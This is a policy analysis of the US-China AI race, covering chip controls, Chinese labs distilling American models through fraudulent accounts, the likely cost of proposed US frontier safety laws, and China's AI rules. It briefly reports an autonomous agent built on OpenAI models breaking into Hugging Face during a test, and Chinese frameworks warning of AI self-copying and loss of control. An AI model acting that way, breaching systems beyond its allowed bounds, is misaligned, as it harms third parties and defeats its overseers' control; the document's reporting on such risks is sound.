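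More Chinese companies are switching to domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that domestic chips would support all of the company's training, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is speeding up its move to Huawei and Alibaba chips. Z.ai has discussed designing its own chip, but the project could take more than two years, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI explores custom chips tailored for its GLM models*. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo told Lin Feng that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

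### Money, talent, electricity and data

Chinese AI start-ups have much less money than their American rivals. Z.ai and MiniMax raised a little over $1 billion between them in Hong Kong in January 2026, whereas SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend more than $74 billion on two supercomputing campuses. The contrast would be smaller for Alibaba or Tencent, which can pay for AI out of their other businesses. But more money wouldn't get a Chinese company past the export controls. The Information reports that Moonshot scrapped its $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

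Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organization GovAI, examines three other inputs that people often count as Chinese advantages. She concludes that none would matter much during an American slowdown.

Those who think China has a talent advantage point to its many science graduates and to well-known researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Yao and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

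Her figures are good evidence against a mass return of researchers to China. They are weaker evidence about younger researchers who never left, because everyone in the sample had already moved to America by 2019. Qian's argument about timing is more convincing, since a change in where researchers choose to live would take years to affect frontier AI, while a safety rule might delay a model by weeks.

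China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Mint describes it as having spare grid capacity. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but neither fact shows that its data centers are short of power. She is more convincing when she argues that extra electricity doesn't supply the missing chips and memory. It does help China run less efficient chips, so it could become a real advantage if Huawei's output grew.

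Chinese and American laboratories mostly train their models on the same text, despite the data advantage China supposedly gets from state surveillance and a huge online population. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns general patterns, mostly from web text. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers.

In post-training, developers refine a model with worked examples, graded tasks and practice problems. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, that this stage used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Post-training relies on specialized data, and surveillance footage is of little use for teaching a model to fix software. China's industry for producing specialized data is still young, which helps explain why its developers want the outputs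 of American models.

### How distillation works

Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to get better at programming. The developer writes many programming tasks and gives them to a stronger American model, the "teacher". It throws away the answers that don't work and keeps the rest, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to produce those answers.

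The stored answer *y* to a task *x* is a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The term p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the task and the answer so far. The total is small when the student would have written nearly the same answer.

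In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a modest example of distillation. They chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) includes the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

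Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). If he is right, an American delay could shrink the lead but never reverse it, which makes the Trump administration's warnings about losing the race harder to understand.

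A student model may still surpass its teacher. It will at best match the teacher if it only imitates, but developers can filter the teacher's answers. If the teacher solves 40% of a set of hard problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student doesn't learn from the failures and may solve more than 40%. The developer can then train the student without a teacher by giving it new problems and rewarding correct answers.

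### How much do Chinese developers rely on it?

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It claimed that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

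| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

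DeepSeek used Claude less than Moonshot overall but more per day, based on averages calculated from Anthropic's totals. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models.

These figures measure how much the companies took, not how much they gained. Some of the traffic had other purposes. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and showing them its answers, and Z.ai of using Claude to grade and clean training data. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts.

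Other accusers share some of the same interests. OpenAI has linked a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that three American security agencies in September accused six Chinese companies of distilling "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024. The Reuters review is more independent and confirms that distillation is common in China. But several of its examples are small models that learned from older American ones, so it can't show how much Kimi K3 gained from distilling Claude.

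Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations of distillation baseless, defended the technique as normal and neutral, and said American companies had disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models (National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026)). The ministry is right that distillation is common. American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Whether distillation works doesn't depend on whether it breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

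People disagree most about how important distillation is. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources.

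### What happened when access tightened

American developers began blocking distillation more aggressively in September 2026, which provides a rough test of these claims. If Chinese developers depended on the outputs of American models, their progress should have slowed afterward.

The new safeguards have reportedly slowed at least two Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date partly because of the safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter. The new chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then, though it may push the release into 2027. A source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models. One company's safeguards are therefore less effective if its competitors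 don't adopt similar ones.

Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to weaker models. Employees said capturing a leading model's full reasoning had become almost impossible. One researcher said "We're finished," but others are still experimenting with new methods.

The forecast of a nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware repeated appears to have come from inside DeepSeek. The estimate is secondhand, but it suggests that DeepSeek can do more than copy. Its staff apparently expected a complete block on distillation to set them back three to six months, whereas a company that could only copy would fall further behind every month after losing access.

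Restrictions on distillation and on chips probably affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to slow intermediate releases first, because they affect post-training, and limits on computing power to slow the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If Chinese developers follow American developers in spending a larger share of their computing power on post-training, a chip shortage will slow that stage too.

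### The case for Chinese resilience

Gul argues that outsiders underestimate China by looking for a single leading company. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so if one or two fail, others can take their place. Several came from unexpected industries. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones, accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year of releasing its first models.

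Having many AI developers protects China against one company's mistakes much better than against a shortage that affects all of them. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, all of which face the same chip controls. Dividing scarce chips among dozens of developers also leaves fewer for the largest training runs. But the number of companies makes enforcement harder, and when one of them finds a better method, the others can learn from it.

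The chip shortage may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that chip limits had forced them to be "more creative", and he estimates that they build comparable models for a tenth of the cost. When GLM-5.5 ran late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company claims, matches models three or four times its size. American developers can also adopt efficient methods once someone publishes them, and they have far more chips.

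Open-weight releases help Chinese developers cope with a shortage of chips for serving customers, but not for training new models. Moonshot, for example, had trouble serving Kimi K2 quickly enough after its launch in 2025. Companies abroad can host an open model for customers whom its developer couldn't serve itself.

### What a follower does when the leader slows

A developer that learns from the leader's outputs and published research is likely to slow down when the leader does, because it has less new material to learn from, while an independent developer would carry on as before. How much their pace differs depends heavily on how long the leader slows down.

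As a simplified example, suppose the best American model gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, as American models recently have, and a Chinese developer keeps pace from seven points behind. Then the Americans stop completely. If the Chinese developer works independently, it keeps gaining 14 points a year. If it only copies, its gains shrink in proportion to the remaining gap. It was gaining 14 points a year when the gap was seven, so its yearly rate is twice the gap, and after *t* years the gap is 7e^(−2t). If it had been making half its progress independently and half by copying, the gap is 14e^(−t) − 7.

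| American pause | Independent developer | Half and half | Pure follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 points behind | 7 points behind | 7 points behind |
| 3 months | 3.5 behind | 3.9 behind | 4.2 behind |
| 6 months | Level | 1.5 behind | 2.6 behind |
| 12 months | 7 ahead | 1.8 ahead | 0.9 behind |

If American developers stopped work for three months, Chinese developers that only copy American models would get about as far as ones that can advance on their own, because they would still have plenty to copy. After a year, the difference would be large. Chinese dependence on American models therefore makes it doubtful that China would race ahead during a long American slowdown, but it would do little to protect the American lead during a short delay. An actual safety rule would also slow American developers far less than a complete stop would.

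Actual Chinese developers probably belong in the middle column. There is good evidence that they follow American releases closely. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. LongCat's training on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's reported estimate suggest that Chinese developers can also make progress of their own, though neither shows how fast.

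The example also assumes that Chinese developers keep the same access to chips and American outputs. Moonshot's forecast of a doubled release interval suggests that its progress could be much slower without rented chips, and tighter safeguards would leave it with less American output to copy. If both restrictions hold, Chinese developers would gain less from an American delay in 2027 than they would have in mid-2026. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term for these reasons, but he thinks the restrictions could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign controls over time.

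## How much would the proposed safety rules slow American developers?

Most duties in the state laws passed so far, and in the main federal bill, don't require developers to wait. Developers must document how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents to the government and, under the federal bill, let outsiders check their work. This takes money and staff time, but it shortens the American lead over China only if it also slows research or delays the release of finished models.

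### What the rules require

The last column follows the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, because Trahan published her November revision only as an outline.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in California | Same computing threshold, then three tiers by company size |
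| Safety plan | Published, updated yearly | Published | Published, reviewed yearly |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the biggest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Provisional orders of 45 days, final orders of 90 days |
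| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

In California, large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect employees who report dangers (ZwillGen, 2025). The 15-day deadline applies to every frontier developer, large or not, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Earlier proposals went further, with outside audits and a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. SB 53 itself still required audits in July 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025).

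The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315, along with the California and New York laws, as a state frontier-safety statute that covers some of the same subjects as the federal bill.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, must also publish a safety plan, follow it, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*,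 roughly five companies are in this top tier.

None of the routine duties requires a developer to get the government's permission to release a model. A developer may publish the report on a new model at the same time as the model. A large developer can't legally build or run a frontier model without registering, but to register it only has to provide names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and pay a fee.

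The safety plan could still cause some delays. In it, the developer has to explain how it uses its risk tests to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and the developer then has to follow the plan. If a company promises to finish a six-week test before every release, the bill makes that promise enforceable. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plans, so the bill's effect on speed would depend partly on regulations that nobody has written yet.

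The outside assessors could also slow the biggest companies. They would report at least every six months on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and recommend corrections. That judgement leaves much more room for disagreement than an audit of whether a company followed its own plan.

Any slowdown would start late. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. The biggest developers would have a year after Commerce licensed an assessor with room for new clients. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, most of these duties would begin in mid-2028.

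### The cost in money

The largest published estimate in this debate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2025 he estimated the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if federal law displaced state AI laws. This figure doesn't measure the cost of compliance. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. If the government collects roughly 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, the estimate implies that state laws would otherwise cost the economy more than $3 trillion.

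The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers the effect of state AI laws in general, including those on hiring and chatbots, on how quickly businesses start using AI. Frontier safety rules apply to the handful of companies that build the models, so the cost of complying with them could be very high or close to zero without changing Wagener's result much.

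The FRONTIER Act's thresholds allow a rougher but more relevant comparison. A company in the top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If each employee costs an assumed $500,000 a year, 1% of that spending, or $33 million, would pay for 66 people to work full-time on writing safety plans, answering auditors and reporting incidents. The real companies spend much more than the minimum. SpaceX plans to spend $74 billion on two computing campuses, more than 2,000 times the yearly cost of that staff.

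The same expense would be a much larger burden for a company that only just qualifies as large. Such a company could spend as little as about $333 million a year on development, and 66 compliance employees would take 10% of that. Its revenue could be as low as $17 million a year, half of what those employees would cost. Its bill should be smaller because it would not need the continuous assessment, but some of the work of writing a plan or hosting an auditor is the same whatever the company's size.

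The fines also differ widely in size. A year of daily $1 million penalties would total $365 million, which is 11% of the minimum development budget in the top tier and more than the minimum budget of a developer classed only as large. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, or 0.2% of the revenue at which most of the state's duties begin.

Lawsuits are harder to budget for than audits. Crowell & Moring describe two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A developer can estimate the price of an audit, but not how much damage a future model will do or how a court will divide the blame. That uncertainty might delay a release more than any reporting duty would, but it would also give the developer a stronger reason to make the model safe.

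Compliance spending slows research only if it uses up something that research needs. Hiring more lawyers doesn't take chips away from a training run, but safety tests use computing power, and audits take time from engineers who understand the models. A company could therefore spend little on compliance and still lose time if the work fell on the few people it could least spare.

### Small companies and differing state laws

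Hardly any small company could afford to cross the computing threshold. Suppose an H100 chip performs 10^15 operations per second, is busy 40% of the time and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot or a legal search tool on someone else's model would normally use far less computing than that.

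The federal bill covers some companies with little or no revenue. The June draft's thresholds were based only on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July text closes this loophole because its lowest tier has no revenue requirement.

Start-ups that modify large open-weight models have a more reasonable worry. The bill counts the original run and any later fine-tuning together as a model's training. It isn't entirely clear whether a company that adds a little training to somebody else's frontier model has "trained" a frontier model itself. If so, a ten-person company might have to publish model reports and disclose incidents. An exemption for cheap fine-tuning, like the one Wiener added to SB 1047, would solve this with almost no loss of safety.

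Differences between state laws add a separate expense, which is greater when the laws conflict than when they merely differ. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so the second law adds only paperwork and perhaps legal fees. But a developer can't comply with both laws if one state requires what another forbids. CCIA's Matt Schruers described a similar problem at the December panel that Keith covered, citing laws that make websites verify their users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

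Schruers argued that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. He gave no figures, and his example comes from online safety law. His argument supports harmonizing rules on websites and chatbots more than overriding frontier safety laws, which exempt most of the businesses he was worried about.

Even a bad patchwork of state laws would cost the biggest developers little. If all fifty states passed their own frontier laws, and each law cost a company $2 million a year with no savings from reusing the same documents, the total would be $100 million a year. That is 3% of the minimum development budget in the federal bill's top tier, but it would be 30% for a company that barely qualified as large. A patchwork would therefore do more to protect the leading American developers from new rivals than to help Chinese developers catch up with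 them.

At the same panel, EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal requirements under ordinary legal principles. That would solve much of the problem of differing state laws without weakening protections, but developers everywhere would have to meet the strictest state's rules.

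### What a delay does to an eight-month lead

Assume that American developers are eight months ahead and that Chinese developers keep moving at a constant speed. If a rule slows American research by a fraction *s*, the lead after *t* months is

L(t) = 8 − s·t.

With research 5% slower, for example, the loss is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months of lead per year.

| Effect of the rule | Lead lost per year | Lead after two years | Time until the lead is gone |
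|---|---|---|---|
| Every release one month late, research unaffected | One month in total | 7 months | Never |
| Research 5% slower | 0.6 months | 6.8 months | 13 years and 4 months |
| Research 10% slower | 1.2 months | 5.6 months | 6 years and 8 months |
| Research 25% slower | 3 months | 2 months | 2 years and 8 months |

After two years, a 5% slowdown in research and a one-month release delay have each reduced the American lead by about a month. After ten years, the slowdown has reduced it by six months, while the delay has still reduced it by only one. A permanent rule that slows research can therefore be more harmful than it appears in its first year.

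Delaying a model's release can also delay research if the company can't start its next training run until the current model is out. A company with two major releases a year, each delayed by a month, would lose two months a year, which is worse than a 10% slowdown. It might have to wait because the same engineers handle both releases and training, or because it needs the income or user feedback from one model to build the next. A company that can use its finished model internally during the delay would lose less time.

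A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to wait before releasing powerful models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would first have to give the National Security Agency access to the model. The agency would have 30 days to check whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. A two-month wait would reduce an eight-month lead to six if companies did nothing useful in the meantime. But companies already test models before release, and Trump's June executive order lets them volunteer models for up to 30 days of government access.

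If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would limit the delay caused by a slow or understaffed agency. The delay after a review is harder to predict, because release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. Fixing a dangerous ability could take a week or require months of retraining.

Emergency orders could stop research as well as releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order would last about four and a half months, more than half of the American lead over China. The Secretary could renew the final order by making a new finding.

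But each order would apply to one developer's model. If one American company had to stop, the others could continue, and the country would lose only that company's lead over the next best. The company could also demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to a court. The country would lose the full four and a half months only if every leading American developer had to stop at once, which would presumably mean that something had gone badly wrong.

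The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Homeland Security Department a similar power to order slowdowns and shutdowns. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The everyday burden would be small by comparison, since companies would mainly have to remain able to shut their systems down and to report covered incidents within 15 days.

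A law with large penalties may still rarely apply. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because its definition of a reportable incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for tests.

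### If AI speeds up AI research

The table assumes that research in both countries proceeds at a steady pace. If AI systems did more of the research, that pace would change, because a developer with better models could improve them faster.

Suppose an American developer's pace doubles every six months for this reason, and a Chinese developer follows the same path eight months later. A one-month pause still shortens the lead by one month, and a rule that makes each step take longer still shortens it by the same amount per year as in the table. But after a year, the American developer would be working at four times its original speed, so it would lose as much progress in a one-month pause as it would have lost in four months at the start.

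The lead would also matter more. An American developer with an eight-month lead would be working about 2.5 times as fast as its Chinese rival at any given moment, compared with about 2.2 times as fast with a seven-month lead. This is the strongest argument for worrying about small delays, since a few weeks could determine how far apart the two countries were during a short and important period.

Chinese developers might not be able to do the same, because they lack the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers. If AI made American research 50% faster and Chinese research no faster, a rule could slow American developers by up to a third before their lead began to shrink. With a 25% slowdown, they would still move at 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times the Chinese pace, and their lead would grow by a month and a half each year.

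A rule that kept developers from using AI in their own research would slow them much more, because it would remove the whole 50% gain. The duties on internal use therefore deserve the closest attention, although most of the public argument is about releases. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would submit a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, which should take little time. Trahan's planned audits of AI-assisted research could take more, depending on whether the work has to stop during the audit. Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving models would directly remove the acceleration.

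### The pauses that companies chose in 2026

The leading American developers have accepted delays of several weeks without any law requiring them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, after the Hugging Face breach, in reinforcement learning for models the company was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published three days later, describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

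Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead. Both companies stopped only some of their work, so they probably lost less progress than the length of the pauses suggests. Neither pause is a reason to think that delaying a release by a few weeks would put China ahead.

OpenAI later accepted less predictable delays. AP reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An open-ended pause is more like an emergency order than a reporting duty, because the company can't plan around a date.

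A company that pauses voluntarily can choose which work to stop and when to restart it, whereas a company under a legal order has to satisfy an official first. OpenAI was also responding to real failures in its own security, and it might have lost the time anyway while it repaired them. If so, its pause is weak evidence of how much an extra legal duty would slow a company down. And because these pauses were voluntary, the companies probably chose ones they could tolerate, while a law would also bind companies that would rather not stop.

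The pauses weaken the common assumption that American developers would work at full speed without safety rules. A rule that prevented a serious breach would also prevent the pause that followed, which would offset some of the time spent on compliance. How much it would offset depends on how often the rules would prevent such accidents, and there is no good estimate of that.

### Evidence from other regulated industries

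Abiri thinks that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He says companies find that well-designed governance helps their development, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than destroying the car industry. The car example is too simple, because both companies also benefited from government subsidies, and not every country with strict standards produced a company like Tesla.

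His argument draws on the Porter hypothesis. The economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate in ways that can recover some of the cost of compliance, or more than all of it. Economists distinguish a weak version, in which rules cause some innovation, from a strong version, in which companies end up better off overall.

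Tests have supported the weak version more than the strong one. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, followed American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%, but the industry didn't produce noticeably more patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, used a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries. Factories under stricter policies tended to do more environmental research, but the benefits didn't cover the costs.

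Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, found that polluting factories were about 4.8% less productive under stricter air pollution rules. They used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. Counties whose air failed federal standards had to impose stricter rules, so the economists could compare factories there with factories in counties that met the standards.

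A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, concluded that environmental regulations generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. The small effects are a good answer to someone who expects regulation to ruin an industry, but they don't support the claim that regulation makes an industry faster.

Pollution rules encourage companies to invent ways of polluting less. AI safety rules would similarly encourage better safety tests, stronger security and more reliable models. These are valuable but might not raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark. They could still help American developers compete if customers or armies want reliability.

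The effect of regulation on factories is a poor guide to the size of its effect on AI developers. A steelworks has to install equipment that makes each tonne of steel more expensive, while a safety plan costs about the same however many people use the model. If the 4.8% loss did apply to AI research, American developers would lose a little under 0.6 months of their lead each year.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it governs software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.

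That effect is much larger than any in the environmental studies, and opponents of regulation are right to take it seriously. But the GDPR applies to nearly anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a free app. Many of those programmers could avoid the law's costs by giving up an app that earned them little. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a frontier model won't abandon it to avoid writing a safety plan. The study therefore gives strong reason not to extend frontier duties to small developers, but it is weak evidence of how those duties would affect OpenAI or Google.

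California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so recent American models provide a little direct evidence of its effect. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and the leading American model in July 2026 scored 162.5. That is a rate of almost 14 points a year, the same as the recent trend. A 25% slowdown would have reduced the gain by about 3.5 points over a year and might have been visible by now. A 5% slowdown would have reduced it by only 0.7 points, less than the one-point difference Epoch treats as a tie.

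## What rules do China and Europe set for their own developers, and has rivalry weakened them?

Chinese developers have to obey their own government's AI rules, although the competition argument usually assumes they can do as they please. OpenAI relied on a version of that assumption in 2025, when it told the White House that state laws would burden American companies but not Chinese ones. Chinese developers do largely escape California's laws, but *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) credits China with the world's first binding rules on generative AI. Most of those rules concern what AI services show or tell the public, and such rules may do little to slow the development of better models.

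### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot in China

No other Chinese regulator has as much power over AI, data and the internet as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Since March 2022, companies have had to file with the CAC any recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

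The CAC and six other authorities extended this system to chatbots and similar services with the Interim Measures of August 2023. Providers must use lawful training data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that companies must also register the model and pass a security assessment before launching a service that could sway opinion or mobilize people, as almost any popular chatbot could.

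Companies also have to meet a national security standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) notes. An earlier technical document, TC260-003 from February 2024, gives an idea of what passing involves. Under that document, a provider needed at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a separate set it was supposed to answer, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

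These requirements can delay a launch. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products once the rules took effect, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Companies can keep training models during such delays because the Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China "rather than internal research and use", as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) puts it.

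China's system is evidence against David Sacks's claim that an "FDA for AI" would make America lose the race. Chinese companies have needed a government assessment before launching public chatbots since 2023, and they have stayed within about a year of the American frontier. This shows that a country can require approval before release and still keep up. But it doesn't show that a demanding safety review would be quick, because testing whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers is much easier than testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

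Since September 2025, companies have also had to mark generated text, images, audio and video with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Complying takes engineering work on products but doesn't affect how models are trained.

The newest binding rule took effect on 15 July 2026 and covers AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Companies may not offer children virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). (AI Safety in China is the newsletter of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.)

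### Which Chinese rules deal with catastrophic risk?

The binding rules described so far protect children, help people recognize fakes and keep politically unwelcome material off the internet. A model could satisfy all of them and still be good at breaking into computer networks. China relies mostly on nonbinding documents to address risks of that kind.

The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes under the CAC's guidance. The first edition, in September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In the preface to the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and urges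 vigilance about whether humans can foresee and control its speed and direction.

Some of this could appear in a warning from Anthropic. But the framework isn't binding, and TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority". The Carnegie Endowment thinks such frameworks may preview future technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC has not hurried to write new binding law since the generative AI rules and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

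One apparent exception is the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. Its new Article 20 directs the state to improve AI ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, and AI Safety in China points out that it belongs to a chapter on general actions the government will take. The article may lead to duties for developers later, but it does not impose any itself. The law is probably less strict than *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests when it describes the new AI provisions as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments.

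Rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, may become binding sooner. In a May 2026 policy, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. For everyday uses such as office work and entertainment, the approach relies on self-assessment and industry self-regulation, according to *Boiling the Frog*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first in the world. An earlier TC260 study identified 11 threats from agents, most of them near-term ones such as leaked data, and proposed eight standards.

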